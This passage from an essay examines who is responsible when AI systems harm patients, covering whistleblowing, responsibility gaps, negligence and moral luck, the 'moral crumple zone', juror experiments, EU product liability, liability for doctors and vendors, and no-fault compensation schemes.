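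These penalties total about $2.1 million, which is trivial beside the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits did far more damage. General Motors said it closed the taxi service because of the cost of the business and growing competition, so the omission was probably not the only cause. Still, if Cruise had described the dragging on the first morning, it would have had a bad accident to explain but also a software correction to offer. By leaving it out, Cruise gave regulators a reason to doubt everything else it told them and left them unable to judge whether the rest of the fleet should stay on the road in the meantime.

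### Engineers and others who know of a danger

Any of those 100 employees could have told a regulator what they knew, and professional codes suggest that some of them should have. The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If someone overrules their judgement in a way that endangers life, they must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main international society for computing, adopted a similar rule in 2018. Its members must report signs of risks that might cause harm, and may need to blow the whistle if managers do nothing. The code also warns that careless reports can themselves do harm.

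The codes have little force in software. An engineer who approves an unsafe bridge can lose their licence, but most people who build AI systems do not need a licence, and a professional society can at most expel them.

It is also debatable when an employee must go outside the company. The philosopher Richard De George argued that whistleblowing is permissible if the product threatens serious harm and the employee has already tried every internal channel, including his superiors. It becomes a duty only if he also has evidence that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think that going public will prevent the harm. This standard is hard to apply to rare errors. Someone who has seen a dosing program propose one fatal overdose in 1,000 tests has reason to be alarmed, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200, so the employer can always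 reply that it was a fluke. De George's standard seems right for going to the newspapers but too strict for a confidential report to a regulator, who can demand more tests.

People who make such reports may lose their jobs. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection is not enough because it focuses on illegal conduct, while many dangers of AI do not involve breaking the law. A month earlier, OpenAI had dropped contract terms under which departing employees could lose their shares if they criticised the company.

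California passed an act in 2025 that protects certain employees of frontier AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but it defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A program that kills patients one at a time in separate incidents would not meet that definition. The EU protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, but until the duties for high-risk systems begin to apply, a developer that leaves a known danger out of its instructions does not breach Article 13. Until then, an employee who knows of such an omission would have to rely on other laws, such as those on medical devices, or on the employer's willingness to listen.

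## Who is responsible for a harm that nobody foresaw

It is harder to say who is at fault when nobody knew that a program could kill patients than when an employee knew and told no one. Suppose a hospital uses a program to read brain scans. A patient has a tumour, but the program reports meningitis because of a pattern in the image that no radiologist would look at. The doctor accepts the report and gives the patient the wrong treatment, and the patient dies.

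People who ask who is responsible for a harm may want to know who caused it, who is to blame, who has to answer for it or who owes compensation. These can be different people. A driver who has his first heart attack at the wheel and hits a cyclist causes her injuries but is not to blame for them. He still has to answer for them by telling her and the police what happened and whether he had any warning signs. In Germany or France, his insurer would normally have to compensate her even though nobody did anything wrong.

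Mishra, in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, distinguishes between responsibility for an outcome, proper conduct and redress, and argues that doctors can use AI accountably even if they cannot follow its reasoning. The distinction is useful in practice because a court or government can make a hospital investigate a death and compensate the family without first deciding who was to blame.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

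A responsibility gap is a situation in which a system causes harm and nobody deserves the blame for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004 for machines that learn, because their makers can neither fully predict nor fully control what they will do. Strange errors, like the one in the brain scan, seem to create such gaps:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if she foresaw it or should have foreseen it.
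2. Nobody can foresee a strange error. People do not notice what triggers it, and they cannot guess which wrong answer will follow, because the program orders the possible answers differently from them.
3. Someone who did not foresee a harm may still be to blame if she skipped an inquiry that would have revealed it.
4. No inquiry would have revealed a strange error, because nobody has a general theory of which patterns in the data cause one.
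5. Therefore nobody is to blame for the harm that a strange error does.

Responsibility depends largely on how precisely a person has to foresee a harm. In 1958, workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that nobody could have expected, and was badly burned. The House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children play, even if the explosion was not. Similarly, the developer of the scan reader cannot predict that the program will mistake this tumour for meningitis, but it can predict that a few scans in several million will get wildly wrong answers and that some of the patients affected may die.

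Developers can act on that general knowledge by keeping the program away from decisions where one wrong answer would be fatal, having a doctor read the scan independently, and telling hospitals and patients that such errors occur. A developer that ignores or conceals the danger is to blame for the resulting deaths, even though it could not have foreseen any particular one.

The claim that no inquiry would have revealed the error is also too strong. If a particular strange error occurs once in 10,000 scans, a test with 30,000 varied scans has a 95% chance of triggering it at least once, even if the testers did not predict it. Researchers built the ImageNet-A collection, for example, by running classifiers on ordinary photographs and keeping those the classifiers got badly wrong. The claim is much more plausible for an error that occurs once in 10 million scans, since a test would need 30 million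 scans to have the same chance of triggering it.

Many unforeseen errors are of a familiar kind, such as the omitted medical tests in the NOHARM study. A developer that misses them because it tested too little is at fault by ordinary standards.

A patient may die even though the developer tested as thoroughly as anyone could reasonably expect, disclosed the danger and added sensible safeguards, and the hospital and the doctor were careful too. In that case, nobody is to blame. This gap in responsibility is no more of a moral scandal than a death from an unpredictable reaction to a well-tested drug. The philosopher John Danaher describes a different problem, which he calls a retribution gap. The family may want someone to suffer for the death when nobody deserves to, and they or a prosecutor may then blame the wrong person.

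### Negligence and luck

Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. It is negligent to omit a precaution if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss.

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have each built a program that reads medical scans. Each could spend $1 million to test its program on scans from older machines, with a 10% chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise kill five patients. If we count each death as a loss of $10 million, the expected loss from skipping the test is 0.1 × $50 million, or $5 million. That is five times the cost of the test, so skipping it is negligent, even though it would probably find nothing. Both companies skip it. Alder's program turns out to have no such flaw, but Birch's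 does, and five patients die.

Birch's engineers may have sincerely believed that their program was safe. The philosopher Holly Smith calls such ignorance culpable when it results from an earlier failure to find out. Her example is a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes with too much oxygen, and who would have known the danger if he had read his medical journal. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person is to blame for the injury or only for not reading the journal.

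Alder's engineers were exactly as careless as Birch's, which sharpens that disagreement. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel called it moral luck when we judge people differently because of something they did not control. If people deserve blame only for what they control, Alder and Birch deserve the same amount. Yet almost everyone would be angrier with Birch, and only Birch would end up in court.

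It is probably best to judge a company's blame separately from what it owes. The two companies are equally to blame for skipping the test, but only Birch has victims, and it owes their families an explanation and compensation. On this view, regulators are wrong to act only after a death, because about nine of every ten companies that behave like these two will be as lucky as Alder, and the regulator will never examine them.

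Luck also affects what careful people ought to feel and do. Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would tell him not to blame himself, but we would think less of him if he felt no worse than a bystander. A careful developer whose program kills a patient has likewise done nothing wrong, but it has a stronger duty than anyone else to find out what happened and to help.

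### Many hands

One company might train a general model to interpret images, another might adapt it into the brain-scan program, a hospital might install the program and a doctor might rely on its report. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called the difficulty of assigning blame when many people contribute to an outcome the "problem of many hands".

Suppose 16 patients a year die if all four parties are careless, and each party that takes proper care halves the number, so only one patient dies if all four are careful. When all are careless, any one of them could have saved eight people by taking care. Four times eight is 32, twice the number of deaths, so blame is not a fixed total to be divided among the parties. Each can complain that the other three did nothing, but that does not reduce its own blame, and all four can be seriously to blame for the same deaths.

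Hospitals often don't decide in advance who has to do what. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, distinguishes legal liability from the duties of clinicians, hospitals and vendors, and concludes that both the liability and the duties remain poorly specified. In one study it covers, radiologists were responsible for diagnosing blood clots in the lungs, but it was unclear who was responsible for 12 missed cases.

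When many people are involved, it can also be harder to see that somebody clearly deserves blame. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) discusses a lawsuit that families of dead patients brought against the insurer UnitedHealth in 2023. The families allege that the company's nH Predict algorithm denied care that doctors had approved, and that the company knew 90% of the algorithm's decisions were wrong but counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth replies that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision. The complaint bases the 90% figure on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the overall error rate may be much lower. But if managers knew that the tool was often wrong and kept using it, there is no responsibility gap, however many engineers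 and case managers were involved.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that people who work with automated systems can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, when an automated system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, even if she had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and its maker from blame.

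In March 2018 a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to take over if the software failed, but she was looking at her phone. Federal investigators found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and had stopped putting a second employee in each car. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

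Vasquez was at fault, since watching the road was her job, but her guilt should not have reduced Uber's. Uber had given one person the task of watching the road for hours in case a mostly reliable system failed, and people are known to do this badly.

A doctor who has to approve hundreds of AI outputs a day is in a similar position, especially as experiments suggest that reviewers often miss the AI's errors. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts hold the doctor responsible if she negligently follows a bad recommendation, but if AI becomes part of the normal standard of care, she may also be liable for ignoring a good one.

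### Whom people blame in experiments

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, tested how people react when a hospital injures a patient. In their first experiment, about 300 people, nearly all British, read a description of an injury caused by an AI system, a human doctor, or the two together. They then rated how responsible the hospital was and how likely they would be to complain or take legal action.

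The hospital's average responsibility score was 5.80 when AI acted alone, 5.10 when a doctor and AI worked together and 4.67 when a doctor acted alone. The highest and lowest scores differ by about 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers vary), which is fairly large for such an experiment. The scores for legal action followed the same order, at 5.46, 4.82 and 4.23.

The second experiment had 602 participants, mostly from Britain and the United States, and divided the collaboration into three types:

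| Who handled the case | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of complaining | Likelihood of legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| AI, with limited oversight by a doctor | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| AI first, then a doctor reviewed its output | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Doctor and AI worked together closely | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Doctor alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

Having a doctor review the AI's output barely helped the hospital, and the small improvement could be due to chance. Close collaboration, in which the doctor combined the AI's advice with her own assessment, brought responsibility and complaints down to about the level for a doctor alone. The result for legal action is less clear, because the score for close collaboration did not differ reliably from the score for either AI alone or a doctor alone.

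People blamed the hospital more when no doctor was involved, but these results do not refute Elish. The questions were about the hospital, so the experiments cannot show whether a closely involved doctor reduced the total blame or took some of it herself. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust*, the researchers suggest that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. That would be reasonable if the doctor forms her own judgement, but if she only clicks "approve", it would protect the hospital's reputation by exposing her to blame.

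Experiments with mock jurors have tested how people judge the doctor. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes a study of a radiologist whose patient sued. Jurors were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had read the CT scan only once, after the AI flagged it, than if he had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, a radiologist missed bleeding in the brain. When AI had found the bleeding, 73% of jurors sided with the patient. When AI had missed it too, 50% did, and this share fell to 34% if jurors also learned how rarely the AI missed such bleeding.

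In 2021 Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked 2,000 Americans about a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a cancer patient. If the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favorably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. If it had recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no similar protection. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* repeated the experiment and extended it to doctors and laypeople in Germany.

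These are all reactions to short invented stories, whereas a real jury hears experts and deliberates for days. But they suggest that a doctor who expects a lawsuit has reason to agree with the AI, because she would be in the worst position in court if she had overruled it and it was right. This makes her review a weaker safeguard, since she can only correct the AI's errors if she is willing to disagree with it.

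### What the victim has to prove

Legal systems divide the cost of an injury in several ways, and an error that nobody could foresee leads to different results under each:

| Basis of the claim | What the patient's family must show | Result if the error was unforeseeable |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone took too little care, and this caused the death | No compensation if everyone was careful |
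| Strict product liability | The product was defective, and the defect caused the death | Compensation possible without any fault |
| Failure to warn | The developer did not warn of a danger that it knew of or should have known of | Compensation only if it concealed or overlooked the general danger |
| No-fault scheme | The treatment caused the death | Compensation |

Even where somebody was negligent, the family may be unable to prove it, because the evidence is in the developer's test records.

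EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, software, including AI, is a product. A developer is liable for a defective program even if it was not careless, and this extends to defects introduced by later updates while the program is under its control. If a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. The court can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal that would have made negligence claims over AI easier, so national law still governs those claims.

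Under the directive, developers have one defence that could cover strange errors. They are not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available, although countries may remove this defence for certain products. A developer would argue that nobody could have discovered that its program would mistake this tumour for meningitis.

In 2001 the English High Court ruled on a nearly identical defence in the EU's previous directive, and held the blood service liable to 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. For part of the period no test could find the virus in a bag of blood, but doctors knew that some bags were infected. The judge held that the defence fails once people know of the danger, even if they cannot tell which bags carry it. The same reasoning suggests that developers who know that strange errors occur could not use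 the defence merely because they do not know which scans will trigger them. The comparison is imperfect, because only some bags were infected, whereas every copy of a program has the same flaw. European courts are also free to decide differently.

Families may also find it hard to show that the program was defective. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A scan reader that makes half as many fatal mistakes as doctors is safer than they are overall, but people don't expect it to mistake a tumour for meningitis. In many American states, plaintiffs must also show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. A developer can answer that retraining the model would have removed this error but introduced others.

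American courts are still deciding whether a chatbot's output is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI. Sermo's *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?* gives another example, *Raine v. OpenAI*, in which Adam Raine's family alleges that ChatGPT contributed to his death. No doctor was involved, so the case depends on how OpenAI designed and safeguarded the product.

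### Doctors, hospitals and developers

When a doctor is involved, she is still the person most likely to be sued, and some authorities want responsibility to stay with her. In Japan, a 2018 health ministry notice treats AI as a tool and leaves the doctor with final responsibility for the diagnosis. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* questions whether this is still adequate now that AI has much more influence on decisions. Law360 reports that the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, published principles that emphasise the doctor's responsibility. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the American Medical Association, the largest organisation of US doctors, objected that the principles would make the doctor solely liable, and argued for shared liability. The legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen was surprised by this emphasis and suggested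 that hospitals that buy or install AI badly should bear some of the liability.

In autumn 2026 the AMA set out a framework that divides responsibility among doctors, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the AMA argues doctors shouldn't have to keep AI from harming patients when so much of the technology is outside their control. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts. Such a clause can make a hospital pay for claims against the company that sold it the software.

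*Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November the AMA went further, calling for laws to protect doctors from liability if an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Under its proposal, hospitals, insurers and vendors that require doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for its harmful errors. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

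Hospitals do not want the liability either. Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, describes "a standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. He says in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) that health care providers are liable in most states when something goes wrong with an AI tool.

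Developers have often used contracts to pass the risk on. In an Alabama case that Bettelheim and Owens mention, a patient died after a screening for heart abnormalities, and the software's developer was not liable because its licence agreement left the final medical decisions to doctors. Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has instead bought malpractice insurance. Anderson takes this as a sign that more companies will accept some liability.

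The AMA's framework would place responsibility on whoever is best able to understand a tool's risks and prevent the harm. This principle is sound, although the AMA has an obvious interest in the outcome. It makes the developer responsible for a flaw in the model, because the developer can correct every copy at once. The hospital is usually responsible if the program is used on unsuitable patients, and the doctor is responsible for accepting an answer that any competent doctor would recognise as wrong. A complete shield from liability for doctors would contradict this principle, because it would protect a doctor who used the program as intended but accepted a plainly absurd result. The shield should cover only errors that a careful doctor could not have detected.

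Compulsory insurance is important because a company cannot pay more than it has. Birch faced a 10% chance of causing losses of $50 million. If it knew it would have to pay all of that, it would spend $1 million on the test. But if Birch owns only $6 million and has no insurance, its expected cost of skipping the test is 10% of $6 million, or $600,000, so skipping it is cheaper. An insurer that would have to pay the full $50 million has a reason to demand the test. Unclear rules also affect patients. Michelle Mello, a law professor at Stanford, argues that uncertainty about liability raises developers' cost of capital and so affects which inventions reach the public and at what price, as Walsh reports for the university's institute on human-centred AI.

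### Compensation without fault

A no-fault scheme pays people injured by a treatment without requiring them to prove that anyone did wrong. New Zealand has had one for accidents since 1974, and in return it bars most lawsuits for damages. The United States has had one for vaccines since 1988. A small tax on each dose pays for the rare serious injuries, and victims generally must apply to the programme before they can sue.

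Vaccines are a good precedent for AI because they help millions of people and gravely injure a few whom nobody can identify in advance. If nobody was negligent, the victim's family gets nothing from a negligence lawsuit. Even when somebody was negligent, few victims sue. In a study of New York hospitals in 1984, fewer than 2% of the patients injured by negligence filed a claim. Lawsuits are also expensive. David Studdert and colleagues found in 2006 that for every dollar paid in compensation on American malpractice claims, lawyers, experts and administration cost another 54 cents.

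A scheme would still have to establish that the program caused the harm. Of the ten patients who die after the screening tool misses their disease, two would also have died under doctors' care. The vaccine programme handles a similar problem by presuming that a vaccine caused certain listed injuries if they appear within a set time. A scheme for AI could presume causation whenever independent doctors find the disease on a scan that the program marked as clear.

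The main objection to a common compensation fund is that developers will take less care if someone else pays. Suppose a developer could spend $2 million to prevent four of the eight deaths that its tool newly causes in every million patients. If it has to pay each family $1 million, preventing those four deaths saves it $4 million. If every developer instead pays the same fixed levy of $8 per scan into the fund, this developer would spend the $2 million and save nothing.

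Charging dangerous developers more would restore their incentive to make tools safer, but when deaths are rare, a developer's record is a poor guide to its safety. A tool that causes eight deaths per million patients and screens 100,000 people a year has a 45% chance of causing none in a given year, compared with 67% for a tool that is twice as safe. The fund would do better to base the levy on large tests and on whether the developer follows good safety practice.

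Evidence from existing schemes is limited but fairly reassuring. A review of hospital records from 1998 found that 12.9% of admissions in New Zealand, where lawsuits were barred, involved an injury from medical care. A similar study in Australia, where patients could sue, had found 16.6%. The studies' methods differed, so they do not show that New Zealand's hospitals were safer, but there is no sign that barring lawsuits made them much more dangerous. The evidence from American states with no-fault car insurance is less reassuring, since some studies found more fatal crashes and others found no effect.

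Making developers strictly liable for every fatal error would give them the strongest incentive to prevent such errors, but it could lead health services to keep using doctors where software would be safer. The screening tool misses 10 fatal cases per million scans and doctors miss 20. If the developer has to pay $1 million for each miss, this adds $10 to the price of a scan. Doctors pay only when someone proves negligence, so their misses may cost the health service much less, and the tool could look more expensive despite being safer. A scheme that charged the same amount for each miss by a doctor or the tool would add $20 per scan for doctors and $10 for the tool, giving the service a financial reason to choose the safer option.

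Such a fund should also be able to recover its money from a developer that was negligent or hid a known danger. The family would get paid promptly, and the fund, with its own experts and the power to demand test records, would bring the difficult lawsuit. Developers would keep most of their incentive to take care, and victims would not have to identify who was at fault before receiving money.

Compensation does not settle who has to answer for a death. New Zealand has a separate commissioner who investigates patients' complaints and can make providers' failures public, whether or not anyone receives money. To investigate an AI error, someone would need the program's records and the exact version running at the time, so hospitals and developers would have to keep both.
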